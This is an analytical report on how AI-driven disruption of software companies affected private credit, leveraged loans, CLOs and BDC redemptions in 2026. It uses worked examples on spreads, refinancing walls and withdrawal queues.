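The March comparison measures changes in share prices during the sell-off. BDC shares fell by about 10 percent on average between October and February, so a difference of 5 percentage points could mean that shares in software-heavy funds fell by roughly 12 or 13 percent and shares in the others by 7 or 8 percent.

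The July comparison uses the ratio of each BDC's share price to its dividend. By that measure, the two groups had converged in the second half of 2025. The comparison's loan data stop at the end of 2025, so it mostly covers the period before the worst of the sell-off. It also groups the BDCs by their software holdings in 2020, so one that has since built up a large software portfolio could still be in the low-exposure group.

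The choice of ratio matters too, because a fund's price-to-dividend ratio can stay the same while its shares lose value. Suppose a software-heavy BDC has a share price of $20 and pays a yearly dividend of $2. If the price falls to $18 and the fund cuts its dividend to $1.80, the shares have lost a tenth of their value, but the price is still ten times the dividend.

The findings suggest that shareholders paid little attention to software exposure during most of 2025 and began to price it late that year. But each of the July groups had only 17 funds, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. Avalos and colleagues add that many people hold BDCs for the dividends, so a risk that builds slowly may not affect the share price until it threatens those dividends.

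Discounts to NAV also widened during the sell-off. If a fund's shares trade 15 percent below NAV and its assets are twice its equity, investors are in effect valuing the loans about 7.5 percent below the manager's figure. Part of the discount can reflect fees or expected dividend cuts, so it only roughly measures investors' doubt about the loans.

The funds themselves had not charged software borrowers for the extra risk. By late 2025, software companies, other technology companies and borrowers in other industries all paid similar spreads. Avalos and colleagues found that software and other technology loans still had similar spreads when they compared loans made by the same fund and adjusted for size and term. Spreads had been falling in every sector, with the largest declines on new loans, and unlisted BDCs charged the lowest spreads.

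If AI raises the share of software borrowers that default each year from 2 to 4 percent, and lenders lose 40 percent of each defaulted loan, they would need an extra 0.8 percentage points of spread to cover the added losses. Lenders may not have needed this extra spread if they lent only to software companies as sound as their other borrowers, or if the danger from AI is exaggerated. But spreads fell everywhere during a long boom in which lenders competed hard for deals, so competition probably explains at least part of why they did not charge it. That would have left them with less income to absorb losses just as the risk was growing.

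### Prices and yields in late 2026

Loan prices fell again in the autumn. In October, distressed leveraged loans reached a six-year high and the selling spread beyond software, according to PitchBook's *Leveraged Loans*. Loans rated CCC lost 2.87 percent, their worst monthly loss since February. Software loans still made up roughly a third of distressed leveraged loans in early November, at least twice their share of the market.

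EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026) reported on November 28 that yields on software loans had risen from about 9 percent early in the year to above 13 percent. It also said distressed software loans reached a record $40.5 billion in March. It gives no source for either figure, but other data make both plausible.

PitchBook counted a record $25 billion of distressed software loans in the Morningstar LSTA index in January, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Distressed Credit Market Continues to Reflect Pressures from Leveraged Loans, High-Yield Bonds* (2026). The March figure of $40.5 billion probably continues PitchBook's series, in which case it would be a 62 percent increase and about 22 percent of the software loans in the index. Bloomberg's separate measure of technology distress rose by half in February.

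Loan prices provide a check on the yield. Suppose a loan pays 7.5 percent interest and the borrower repays it in full after three years. A buyer earns about 9 percent a year if the price is 96 cents on the dollar, 12 percent at 89 cents and 13 percent at 87 cents. Octus's figures imply that the average price was about 96 cents in mid-January, which fits the starting yield of 9 percent. A yield above 13 percent would mean that prices were lower in November than in the first sell-off. PitchBook's October reports are consistent with this but do not confirm the yield figure.

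EconoTimes calls the 13 percent yield a cost of borrowing, but companies with existing loans still pay the interest set by their contracts. The higher yield affects them when they have to refinance.

EconoTimes reports that the gap between yields on software loans and the wider market grew from about one percentage point in January to more than three. Two extra points a year would cover the losses if an additional 5 percent of software borrowers defaulted every year and lenders lost 40 percent on each loan. Investors probably expect fewer defaults than that, because they also want compensation for uncertainty and for holding loans that are hard to sell. But they still seem to expect far more than the 0.6 percent that Fitch recorded.

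### AI, interest rates or high purchase prices?

AI is not the only possible reason for the fall in software loans. Most of these companies have floating-rate debt, and many of their owners bought them at high prices between 2020 and 2022, when interest rates were low.

Interest rates explain much of the trouble in private credit as a whole. Fitch blamed them for the 2025 defaults, because few borrowers had protected themselves against higher rates. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve raised its target range to between 3.75 and 4 percent, its first increase since 2023. Yang reports that Lyle Margolis of Fitch also argues that uncertainty about rates and inflation has slowed sales of companies, so owners cannot sell troubled ones before their loans fall due.

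Interest rates are a poor explanation for the February sell-off. The Federal Reserve did not raise them until seven months later, and borrowers had become better able to pay. The share of borrowers whose EBITDA did not cover their interest had fallen from 23.1 percent in December 2023 to 13.4 percent in early 2026, according to the ACC. Higher rates would also have hurt other leveraged loans, whose prices barely fell in February.

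September's interest rate increase has a small effect compared with a loss of customers. A quarter-point increase adds $0.9 million to the annual interest of the invented company with $360 million of debt, while the 15 percent fall in revenue reduced its EBITDA by almost $25 million. Several more increases could still push a company with little spare cash into default.

High purchase prices explain another part of the weakness. Median revenue growth among the software borrowers in the ACC's data slowed from 18.8 percent to 4.2 percent over three years. An owner that paid for 19 percent growth and got 4 percent overpaid, regardless of how AI affects the company later. Agents released in early 2026 cannot have caused much of the slowdown, although earlier AI tools may have contributed.

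The lenders can still be safe in that case. Suppose the invented company never loses revenue, and its EBITDA grows by 20 percent to $72 million, as the median software borrower's did in Houlihan Lokey's data. If buyers now pay 35 percent less for each dollar of EBITDA, the company is worth $702 million instead of the $900 million its owner paid. The owner has lost $198 million on paper, but the company is still worth almost twice its debt. Software owners can therefore suffer large losses while defaults stay low.

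Loan prices fell suddenly in early 2026 because investors had come to expect the companies to earn less, and AI is the most likely reason. The selling was strongest in software, and Octus found the lowest prices among the companies most exposed to AI. The prices that owners paid for the companies in 2021 do not explain the sudden fall, since everyone already knew them.

The causes of the autumn decline are harder to separate because interest rates had just risen and loans outside software were falling too. But the wider gap in yields suggests that investors saw a particular problem in software. Apollo's *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse* attributes the distress to both AI and rates that stay high for longer.

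A better test would compare similar loans to companies that differ in their exposure to AI. LSEG, a financial data company, has sorted 633 software companies with loans held by CLOs into three groups by how easily AI could displace them. It considered switching costs, data, regulation and how deeply customers rely on the product. If AI is the main cause, loans to the most vulnerable group should fall further than loans of the same age to equally indebted companies in the safest group. If interest rates matter most, the most indebted companies should do worst in every group and in other industries. If the problem is the prices owners paid for the companies, loans from 2021 should do worse than loans from 2024 to equally vulnerable companies.

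The comparison has to account for debt and growth because KBRA found that the companies most at risk from AI were often already weak. Even then, prices reflect only what investors believe about AI. Gross retention, the share of subscription revenue a company keeps from existing customers each year, would show whether customers are leaving. If a borrower defaults with debt of 8 times EBITDA and gross retention of 95 percent, debt is the more likely cause. If it had modest debt and its retention fell from 90 to 75 percent after customers adopted AI agents, the case for blaming AI is much stronger.

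## Can software companies refinance their debt when it falls due?

A software company can pay its interest every quarter and still default when its loan matures, because it then owes the whole principal. Suppose a company has EBITDA of $20 million and owes $100 million at 9 percent. Each year it pays $9 million in interest and spends $6 million on taxes, equipment and other items, which leaves $5 million. If it put that money toward the debt, along with the interest it saved as the debt shrank, it would need about 12 years to repay a loan that lasts only five or seven.

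Many of the software buyouts of 2020 to 2022 used seven-year loans with little scheduled repayment, according to EconoTimes. The owners planned to repay the loans by selling the company or borrowing again, rather than from the company's own cash. A new lender has to judge whether customers will still be paying five or more years from now, so it may turn away a company even if all its customers have renewed so far. Octus warns that refinancing could become more expensive or difficult whether or not the business has deteriorated.

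Companies normally refinance large loans 18 to 24 months before they fall due, according to Wall Street Journal coverage cited in *Riskkapitalets skuldmur* (Colliander, 2026). For a loan due in June 2028, that means between June and December 2026.

Some companies could use spare cash to reduce their debt before it falls due. Octus thinks executives of listed software companies are reluctant to do so, because early repayment could look like an admission that AI threatens the business. ZoomInfo, which sells data on business contacts, spent $407 million buying back its own shares in 2025, more than its free cash flow of $390 million. Investors were meanwhile demanding a spread of 6.7 percentage points on its notes due in 2029.

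### How much falls due, and when

About $65 billion of software companies' leveraged loans fall due in 2028 and 2029, and some $45 billion of that is rated B- or lower, according to EconoTimes. B- is one step above the CCC ratings. The $65 billion is roughly a third of all software loans in the main US index.

The estimate probably comes from Apollo, since CFi.CN's *AI重创软件股 650亿债务墙2028逼近* (2026) gives it alongside comments by Apollo's chief economist. Apollo's earlier chart, *Software* (2026), took its maturity data from PitchBook. In Morningstar's *PitchBook's Lukatsky on Where Cracks Are Appearing in Private Credit*, PitchBook's head of credit research, Marina Lukatsky, gave a compatible figure of about $40 billion for software loans due in 2028 alone, more than half of them rated B- or lower.

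Separate LSEG data also support the estimate. In *Quantifying Software Risk in CLOs*, Li, Weng and Lu (2026) found that 24.5 percent of the software loans held by CLOs mature in 2028 and 20.7 percent in 2029, together about $74 billion, but their definition of software includes IT and professional services. Only 12 percent mature in 2026 and 2027 combined.

Most of the larger figures cover more kinds of debt. Bloomberg's *Private Markets' Software Pain Is About to Get a Lot Worse* (2026) counts bonds as well as loans, and includes all technology companies, not just software companies.

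| Source | What it counts | Due | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Software leveraged loans | 2028–2029 | $65 billion |
| Colliander | Low-rated loans to software companies owned by private equity | 2028–2029 | About $100 billion |
| Bloomberg | High-yield bonds and leveraged loans of technology companies | Through 2028 | Over $200 billion |
| S&P Global | Software debt | 2028–2029 | $386 billion |

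The first two rows should be close, since both describe leveraged loans and private equity firms own most of the borrowers. The broader category of software and services probably explains the difference between them. Colliander's figure is a third of the $300 billion that private equity-owned companies in all industries must refinance in those two years. CLOs hold about two-thirds of leveraged loans, so $74 billion in CLOs implies around $110 billion in the whole market on LSEG's broad definition.

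Whichever count is right, companies have much more to refinance than they are used to. Across all industries, private equity-owned companies had an average of only about $60 billion of debt falling due in each two-year period between 2023 and 2025. In Europe, the consultancy AlixPartners estimates that €7 billion to €8 billion of software loans fall due in 2028.

Private credit maturities are harder to count. Murugaboopathy, a Reuters journalist, analyzed the filings of 74 BDCs and found that about $15 billion of their $84 billion of assets matured in 2026, with maturities peaking in 2028 and 2029. Those figures cover every industry. The best evidence on software is S&P's data on middle-market CLOs, reported by the Taiwanese site Yam News. In late 2025, about half of the software and IT services loans in these CLOs were due by the end of 2028.

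If the same is true of all US private credit, lenders had roughly $150 billion to $200 billion of software loans due by then, based on the earlier estimate that software makes up 21 to 29 percent of the market. Borrowers have since replaced or extended some of these loans. Private lenders probably still have more software debt coming due than leveraged loan investors do, though the $65 billion gets most of the attention. Tony Yoseloff of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner also thinks private credit has the bigger problem, partly because of loans due in 2027 and 2028, according to Zhitong Caijing's *“AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力* (2026).

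Lotfi Karoui of PIMCO wrote that software borrowers' modest refinancing needs in the near term limit the risk of an abrupt rise in distress, as Murugaboopathy reports. This gives companies some time, but it helps only those that can use it to increase their earnings or win back lenders' confidence.

### What lenders offered in 2026

The leveraged loan market closed to software companies after the sell-off at the end of January. Tracy and Azhar of Reuters reported that no software deals were under way while banks waited for prices to recover. Team.blue, a European provider of digital services, postponed extending its €1.35 billion loan, which was not due until September 2029.

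Strong companies could refinance, but at a higher interest rate. A banker told Octus that a software company with modest debt and good cash flow would pay 0.5 to 1 percentage point more than before the disruption. Imprivata, which sells software to health care providers, extended a $1.33 billion loan by two years to 2029, and the loan's spread over the benchmark rate rose from 3 to 3.75 percentage points. The banker said that lenders would not lend to some riskier companies at any spread.

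Software's share of private credit lending to private equity-owned companies fell from 22 to 15 percent. If total lending had stayed the same, software companies would have received nearly a third less money. Software's share of the number of deals fell from 16 to 12 percent, according to Vukelj.

Some of that decline may reflect weaker demand, because private equity firms were buying fewer companies. But Vukelj found that bankers had to approach dozens of lenders on behalf of software borrowers that once had plenty of offers. In most of the year's software deals, existing lenders refinanced or extended the company's debt.

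Two loans show how widely the terms varied. Calero, which sells software for managing expenses, borrowed $350 million from Comvest at 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate and repaid its previous lenders, MidCap and Golub. Highspot and Seismic, which both make software for sales teams, borrowed more than $600 million for their merger at 4.75 points over the benchmark. The median private credit loan in 2025 was priced at 5 points over the benchmark.

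On a loan of Calero's size, the difference of 1.75 points costs about $6 million a year. That difference is hard to attribute entirely to AI. Lenders did not think Calero was safe from AI, but the merged company's software, which helps sales staff find and present material, seems at least as easy to imitate. The merged company probably got a lower rate partly because of its size and prospects, and because banks and direct lenders competed to finance it. Its loan even started with recurring revenue covenants, a feature of the easy credit of earlier years. Lenders were also considering an $800 million loan for Brookfield's purchase of Actimize, whose software helps financial firms comply with regulation, because they saw that niche as more resilient to AI.

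Higher spreads alone would not ruin a company with moderate debt. The average software loan held by CLOs has a spread of 3.4 points, so with the benchmark at 4 percent, the company in the opening example would pay $7.4 million a year in interest on $100 million of debt. Its interest coverage would be 2.7, falling to 1.9 if it refinanced on Calero's terms. For a company with the same debt but EBITDA of only $12.5 million, coverage would fall from 1.7 to 1.2. If this second company had to pay 13 percent, the yield at which software loans reportedly traded in November, its interest would exceed its EBITDA.

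To refinance, companies with a lot of debt therefore have to pay some of it down as well as accept higher borrowing costs, and the money to pay it down usually has to come from their owners. The companies can also ask their existing lenders to postpone repayment.

### Does an extension solve the problem?

In an amend-and-extend deal, existing lenders postpone a loan's maturity, usually in return for a higher spread or a fee. Vukelj describes three prominent private equity-owned software companies that used such deals in 2026 instead of taking out a new loan. After Sophos, a cybersecurity company owned by Thoma Bravo, failed to agree a refinancing with private lenders, its leveraged loan investors agreed in the autumn to postpone the maturity of loans of $1.66 billion and €450 million. Proofpoint, another cybersecurity company, extended a $4.3 billion loan in July.

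Proofpoint's case suggests that a weak rating does not rule out an extension. The company was rated B- and its loans had lost almost 5 cents on the dollar by the end of February, according to Li and colleagues, but its lenders still preferred to wait.

Whether extending a loan pays off depends mainly on how the borrower's earnings change. Suppose a company owes $100 million and has EBITDA of $16 million, and new lenders will lend at most 5 times EBITDA. The company can borrow only $80 million, which is $20 million less than it owes, so its existing lenders extend the loan by three years and raise the spread by 0.75 percentage points.

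| Annual change in EBITDA | EBITDA after three years | What new lenders would provide | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8% | $20.2 million | $101 million | None |
| 0% | $16 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| −8% | $12.5 million | $62 million | $38 million |

The company's EBITDA needs to grow by almost 8 percent a year to close the gap. The median private credit borrower's EBITDA grew by 7.9 percent in the year to early 2026, so an extension would have been enough for a typical company. If the company is losing customers to AI, an extension leaves the lenders worse off, because they collect an extra $2.25 million in interest over the three years but the shortfall grows by $18 million.

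An extension is more likely to work if the company's owner puts in new money. Clearlake invested up to $175 million in symplr, which makes software for hospitals, and lenders extended the company's loans to 2030 and 2031. The money helps most if the company uses it to reduce debt or improve its product.

Solera, whose software serves car insurers, repair shops and dealers, has about $8 billion of loans due in 2028 and 2029. It had planned to go public in 2024 and repay its debt with the proceeds, but the offering never happened. Colliander reports that the loans trade at 77 to 93 cents on the dollar. Carlyle's head of credit, Mark Jenkins, sees no reason for interest rates to fall in the foreseeable future, so companies like Solera cannot count on cheaper debt.

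The loans not yet refinanced may also be worse than average, because the strongest borrowers can refinance first. Michael Htun of the asset manager Kartesia raised this worry in *CLO managers brace for software loan maturity wall* (Gaw, 2026). He said that at least half of the debt due in 2028 dates from a time of much looser financial conditions.

Extensions also move the problem to later years, and about 20 percent of the software loans in CLOs already mature in 2031. Lenders will have avoided many needless defaults if AI disruption turns out to be mild, but if it is severe, they will still hold loans they could have settled in 2028, when the companies were worth more.

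### Can borrowers move to another market?

A company that private lenders turn away might be able to get a leveraged loan instead. To find out how often companies switch, Banegas and colleagues at the Federal Reserve used PitchBook's records of loans to middle-market firms, which typically have annual revenue of $10 million to $1 billion. They classed firms with revenue above $250 million as larger, and sorted firms that had borrowed since 2020 by the markets they had ever used.

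| Firms | Private credit only | Leveraged loans only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 16% | 43% | 41% |
| Smaller | 57% | About 18% | About 25% |
| Software, all sizes | About half | – | – |

To measure switching, the economists looked at firms that had received a new loan in the previous 12 months and compared that loan with the firm's earlier borrowing. If 100 of these firms had previously taken leveraged loans and 30 of them now borrowed from a private lender, the switching rate into private credit would be 30 percent. The economists calculated this rate every quarter and examined how it differed in periods when leveraged loan investors demanded an unusually large reward for risk.

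Firms switched to private credit when leveraged loans were hard to get. The rate of switching reached about 50 percent in early 2023, near the peak of the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, and the firms that switched accounted for roughly a quarter of new private credit. Many returned to leveraged loans when that market recovered. More recently, as private lenders became stricter, larger firms increasingly moved to leveraged loans, but few smaller firms did.

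Software companies are smaller on average than other borrowers and depend more on private credit. When leveraged loans became scarce, software companies that could borrow in both markets moved to private credit, much as other firms did. Few moved from private credit to leveraged loans, especially in recent years. Software companies therefore have fewer alternatives than most borrowers if private lenders cut back on lending.

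The results may overstate how hard it is for some companies to switch markets. A firm that has only used private credit may have chosen it for speed or flexible terms, and might get a leveraged loan if it needed one. But the switching rates count only firms that found a lender, so they leave out any company that both markets turned away. All the periods of tight credit that the economists identified were in the leveraged loan market. Their conclusion that smaller firms would suffer most if private lenders pulled back is a reasonable inference from past borrowing, but they have not observed a large pullback.

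### Why CLOs avoid the weakest loans

A software company that tries to switch to a leveraged loan needs collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) to buy the loan, since they hold about two-thirds of leveraged loans. CLOs' rules make it costly for them to own many loans with very low ratings.

A CLO must regularly compare its loans with the notes it has issued, in an overcollateralization test. It counts most loans at face value, even if their market price has fallen. But if loans rated CCC or lower make up more than a set share of the pool, usually 7.5 percent, it must count the excess at market price.

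Suppose a CLO holds loans with a face value of $500 million and has issued $460 million of notes. The ratio of loans to notes is 108.7 percent. Rating agencies then downgrade several software companies, and CCC loans rise to 12.5 percent of the pool, or $62.5 million. The limit is $37.5 million, so the excess is $25 million. If the excess loans trade at 70 cents on the dollar, they count as $17.5 million, which reduces the loan total to $492.5 million and the ratio to 107.1 percent.

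If the contract requires at least 107.5 percent, the CLO fails the test even though no borrower has missed a payment. It must then use interest that would have gone to the most junior investors to repay senior notes until the ratio recovers. In this case the CLO has to repay about $1.9 million. If its loans earn 7.5 percent and its notes cost 6 percent, it has about $2.5 million left each quarter before fees, so the junior investors would lose most of one quarter's income. Further downgrades or lower prices could cut off their income for much longer.

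A manager close to the limit on CCC loans has good reason to avoid a B- software loan, because a one-step downgrade would make it a CCC loan. This makes most of the $65 billion due in 2028 and 2029 harder to refinance. Managers who already own such a loan have a reason to extend it, because if they refuse and the company defaults, the loan will usually count for even less in the test. These incentives help explain why existing lenders agreed to extensions in 2026 while new lenders stayed away.

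Li and colleagues tested how close CLOs are to the limit. In March 2026, loans rated CCC or lower made up an average of 7 percent of the pools of CLOs that buy leveraged loans. They first modeled a one-step downgrade of every software company in the group most vulnerable to AI. The average rose to 7.6 percent, and seven of the 20 managers with the most software loans exceeded 7.5 percent across their portfolios. In a harsher scenario, they downgraded that group by two steps and the larger middle group by one. The average rose to 13 percent, and all 20 managers exceeded the limit.

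The harsher scenario is a stress test rather than a forecast, since it assumes that rating agencies downgrade about two-thirds of the software loans at once. Older CLOs would struggle most. Those that can no longer freely buy new loans already had 14 percent of their pools in CCC loans. CLOs that buy private credit have more room, because their limit on CCC loans is commonly about 17.5 percent. They held 11.8 percent on average, which rose to only 15 percent in the harsher scenario.

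### Why CLOs rarely have to sell

A failed test redirects a CLO's cash but does not normally require it to sell loans. Holders of its notes cannot ask for their money back early, and its ordinary loans count at face value in the test, so a fall in market prices does not by itself create a need for cash. A CLO can keep a software loan that trades at 75 cents on the dollar until the company repays it or defaults.

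Managers may still choose to sell before a downgrade. In February, they spent weeks searching their portfolios for companies at risk from AI, which caused bouts of selling, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Up to $150 Billion CLO-Held Loans Face AI Risk* (2026). If many managers fear the same downgrades, their sales can push prices down much as forced sales would. CLOs that use their cash to repay notes also have less to spend on new loans.

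JPMorgan estimates that $40 billion to $150 billion of loans are in industries that AI might disrupt, including some outside software. This range measures the loans' face value and is not a forecast of losses. The upper figure is close to the $163 billion of software and related loans that Li and colleagues found in CLOs, of which they put only $16 billion in the most vulnerable group.

If a quarter of the $150 billion defaulted and lenders lost 40 percent of the money in those loans, the loss would be $15 billion. It would be $24 billion if lenders recovered only 36 cents on the dollar, the figure in a September report by J.P. Morgan Asset Management cited in EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026). CLOs hold about $1 trillion of loans. If the average CLO has the same 8 percent cushion below its notes as the one in the example, the most junior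 CLO investors could together absorb around $80 billion of losses before noteholders lost anything.

Some CLOs would do much worse than the average. Janus Henderson, an asset manager that sells CLO funds, found in June 2026 that stressed technology loans made up 1.5 percent of the pool in the least exposed quarter of US CLOs and 4.6 percent in the most exposed quarter. In a $500 million pool, 4.6 percent is $23 million. Even if those loans became worthless, the remaining $477 million would exceed the $460 million of notes.

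Prices have followed the same pattern so far. By late March, the sell-off had mainly hurt the lowest-ranking CLO investments, while senior notes were stable, according to *The Case of AI Disruption and CLO Dispersion* (2026) by PGIM, which manages CLO investments. A software downturn therefore seems more likely to reduce CLOs' demand for weak loans than to cause large losses on their senior notes.

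### What a retreat would mean for other companies

Smaller companies outside software also depend on private credit, and a fund that does not get its software loans back on time has less money to lend them. For example, if a fund holds $100 million of loans, a quarter of them to software companies, and borrowers normally repay a fifth of its loans each year, it has $20 million a year to lend again. If it extends the $5 million of software loans that fall due in a year, it has only $15 million.

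Borrowers in other industries may notice little change at first. If the fund used to put 22 percent of its new lending into software, they were getting $15.6 million a year. If it stops making new software loans, it can lend them the $15 million, nearly as much as before. But if it has to use $5 million of that to pay departing investors or its own lenders, it can lend them only $10 million, about a third less than they used to get.

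Lukatsky saw signs of this in the summer of 2026. Funds facing heavy withdrawal requests were slowing their lending, and those that depended on individual investors were pulling back. Lenders had become more selective, and spreads were widening slightly. But she said money coming in from institutions still exceeded withdrawals by individuals.

Banegas and colleagues conclude that if private lenders cut back, firms' switching to other lenders could soften the effect but not offset it. They report that larger and smaller firms each account for about half of private credit. If larger firms moved to the leveraged loan market, private lenders would have more money for smaller ones. Some smaller firms could also borrow from banks, though usually in smaller amounts.

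That relief depends on the leveraged loan market staying open to companies outside software. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that $862 billion of debt across all industries falls due from 2027 through 2029, and that nearly half of it is rated B3 (Moody's equivalent of B-) or lower. Companies with no exposure to AI will therefore be looking for new loans at the same time as software companies. If both markets tightened together, a financially healthy machinery maker with $100 million in revenue could struggle to replace its loan even if its business had not changed.

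## Could investor withdrawals force private credit funds to sell loans?

A fund that has to pay departing investors has less money for companies like that machinery maker, and it may have to sell loans. Most private credit funds never face this problem. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* (Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2026) found that the funds last 10 to 12 years on average, longer than most of the loans they make, and that investors' equity typically covers 65 to 80 percent of their assets. Investors in these funds have to wait for borrowers to repay, and investors in listed BDCs can only get out by selling their shares to someone else.

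Semi-liquid funds are the exception. Besides the $161 billion of net assets in perpetual BDCs, the Federal Reserve counted $80 billion in interval funds in the second half of 2025. Interval funds had gross assets of $119 billion, so they borrowed about 49 cents for each dollar of equity, compared with 90 cents at perpetual BDCs. If both kinds of fund paid out 5 percent of NAV, the usual quarterly cap, investors would receive about $12 billion a quarter.

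### Why an investor may gain by leaving early

Suppose a semi-liquid fund reports NAV of $100 million and has $90 million of debt. Its loans have lost about 5 percent of their value, but the manager has not yet recorded the loss, so the true NAV is $90 million. For each $1 of reported NAV, anyone who leaves now receives $1 for shares worth 90 cents. If half the investors could leave at once, the fund would pay them $50 million, and the other half's shares would be worth 80 cents per $1 of reported NAV.

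With a 5 percent cap, the fund pays out only $5 million in the first quarter, and the remaining shares are still worth 89.5 cents. The cap protects the investors who stay, but it doesn't reduce the gain on each share the fund buys back. Investors who suspect the valuation is too high therefore still have a reason to request redemptions. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the same incentive to redeem before others.

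Early withdrawals are also easier to pay. The fund can use its cash and sell leveraged loans, which have a market. To pay later withdrawals, it has to borrow more or find buyers for its private loans, and the investors who remain bear the cost.

A cap also creates a queue, so investors who expect to need their money next year have a reason to request it now. In the third quarter of 2026, investors asked to withdraw about 10 percent of the shares in the Blackstone Private Credit Fund (BCRED), and the fund bought back 5 percent. The fund said that investors who had asked in the second and third quarters would get about 75 percent of their money within roughly 90 days, according to JRJ's *黑石私募信贷基金第三季度赎回申请约43亿美元 赎回上限设为5%* (2026). An investor would receive 75 percent if the fund paid half of the request and then half of the remainder a quarter later.

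### Withdrawals in 2026

Withdrawal requests at BCRED, the largest fund of its kind, rose from 1.8 percent of its shares in the third quarter of 2025 to 4.5 percent in the fourth and 7.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to JPMorgan figures in Earnout Investor Club's *The Gate Swings Shut*. Inflows to perpetual BDCs were shrinking at the same time. The Federal Reserve found that in the first quarter of 2026, the withdrawals these funds accepted exceeded their inflows for the first time since the funds were created.

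Investors withdrew $12.7 billion from non-traded business development companies (BDCs) in the first half of the year, according to *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line* (Kelly, 2026). In the third quarter they asked 19 of these funds for another $13.8 billion, or 11.5 percent of net asset value, down from 12.7 percent at the same funds a quarter earlier. The funds paid about 40 percent of these requests, leaving $8.2 billion unmet, according to figures from the investment bank Robert A. Stanger in *KKR's K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026).

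Withdrawal requests differed widely between funds. The Blue Owl and Goldman Sachs figures below come from KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report from October 2026.

| Fund | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRED (Blackstone) | 7.9% | About 10% | About 10% | About 9% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | – | 18.8% | 16.8% | – |
| Blue Owl Technology Income | – | 38.1% | 39.0% | – |
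| GS Credit (Goldman Sachs) | – | 3.2% | 2% | – |

*Withdrawal requests in 2026 as a share of each fund's shares.*

These percentages overstate how many investors newly decided to leave, because investors whose requests are only partly met usually ask again. Blue Owl said repeat requests made up most of the third-quarter total at its Credit Income fund. If that fund redeemed 5 percent of its shares in the second quarter and investors resubmitted every unmet request, repeat requests would have been about 14.5 percent of its shares in the third quarter and new requests about 2 percent. The same calculation gives new requests of about 4 percent at the Technology Income fund, and about 4 percent at BCRED in the fourth quarter. New requests were higher than these estimates if some investors did not ask again, but they may already have been below the 5 percent cap at all three funds.

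Funds will still take a long time to clear the backlog. A fund with requests for 39 percent of its shares needs ten quarters to pay everyone at 5 percent a quarter, even if nobody else asks to leave. Kelly quotes an industry executive who said some clients could not get their money out for two years. An earlier article, *Pace of investors selling nontraded BDCs slows but remains significant, says Fitch* (2026), quotes another executive who thought withdrawal requests might be "cresting".

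BCRED's fourth-quarter redemption requests support that view. They totaled about $3.7 billion, down 13 percent from the third quarter and 18 percent from the second, and the fund expected to pay about 55 percent of them (JRJ's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%*, 2026). BlackRock's main private credit fund also received fewer requests in the third quarter (KSL's *BlackRock private credit fund redemption requests ease in third quarter*). Managers told the research firm Wolfe that requests could fall below 5 percent of NAV by the first half of 2027, though they have an incentive to sound optimistic.

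Withdrawal requests have eased more than sales of new shares have recovered. BCRED's sales of new shares were still weak in December, according to CNFOL's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026). Glenn Schorr, an analyst at Evercore, thinks weak sales may now be a more lasting problem for these funds than withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report found that BDCs were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving them than coming in, according to Yicai.

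### How the managers responded

Blackstone first tried to pay every investor who asked to withdraw from BCRED, its private credit fund. In the first quarter it allowed a record quarterly payout, according to GMT8 Press' *Private credit's retail moment is colliding with liquidity reality*. It raised the withdrawal limit to 7 percent of shares, and the firm and its employees put in money to cover the remaining requests. Paying in full shows investors they can get out, which should make them less anxious to leave. But requests rose to about 10 percent in the next quarter, and Blackstone then enforced the cap, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge* (2026).

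The full payment may not have caused that rise. Software loan prices had fallen sharply in February, and several other large funds had limited withdrawals in March, so investors had other reasons to worry. Morgan Stanley's $7.6 billion North Haven fund, for example, bought back 5 percent of its shares after investors asked to redeem 10.9 percent, according to ABF Journal's *The Liquidity Reckoning*. BlackRock restricted withdrawals from its $26 billion HPS Lending Fund that month.

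KKR had an easier decision in the autumn, when investors in its K-FITS fund asked to redeem 5.06 percent of the shares. The fund paid them all. Going slightly over the cap cost it very little and avoided creating a queue of investors waiting to redeem.

In February 2026, Blue Owl announced a sale of about $1.4 billion of loans from three of its funds to pension and insurance investors. *Private Credit Regulation* (2026), a blog post, also describes the sale. Blue Owl put the price at 99.7 percent of face value. The sale was negotiated with long-term investors and was not rushed, so it is weak evidence of what a fund would get for software loans if it needed cash within days. It does show that a manager can sometimes find buyers for private loans even during a sell-off.

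One of the three funds, Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, also stopped its quarterly offers to buy back shares. It planned instead to return money to all shareholders as borrowers repaid their loans or the fund sold them. Nobody can gain by asking first, because everyone receives the same amount per share at the same time. But an investor who needs all of their money can no longer request it, and many investors saw the change as a block on withdrawals.

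### How much of this was about software?

Blue Owl's two large non-traded funds offer the most useful comparison because they have the same manager. In the third quarter, investors asked to redeem 39 percent of the shares in the fund that concentrates on technology and 16.8 percent of those in the more general one. The gap fits the view in PGIM's *Investors at the Private Credit Gate* that concentrated software lending, along with alarming headlines, led investors to ask for their money. But this comparison covers only one pair of funds, whose investors and past returns may also differ. Comparing funds across managers is harder because managers label software loans differently.

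Requests of 39 percent are also much larger than the losses Blue Owl has reported so far. At Blue Owl Technology Finance, a related fund, software loans on non-accrual made up only 0.1 percent of the portfolio at fair value and 0.6 percent at cost. Even a fund that had lent only to software companies and had 90 cents of debt for each dollar of equity would lose 19 percent of its NAV if a quarter of its loans defaulted and it lost 40 percent on each. Investors who expect a smaller loss can still have reason to leave if they think the reported NAV is somewhat too high or the queue will get longer.

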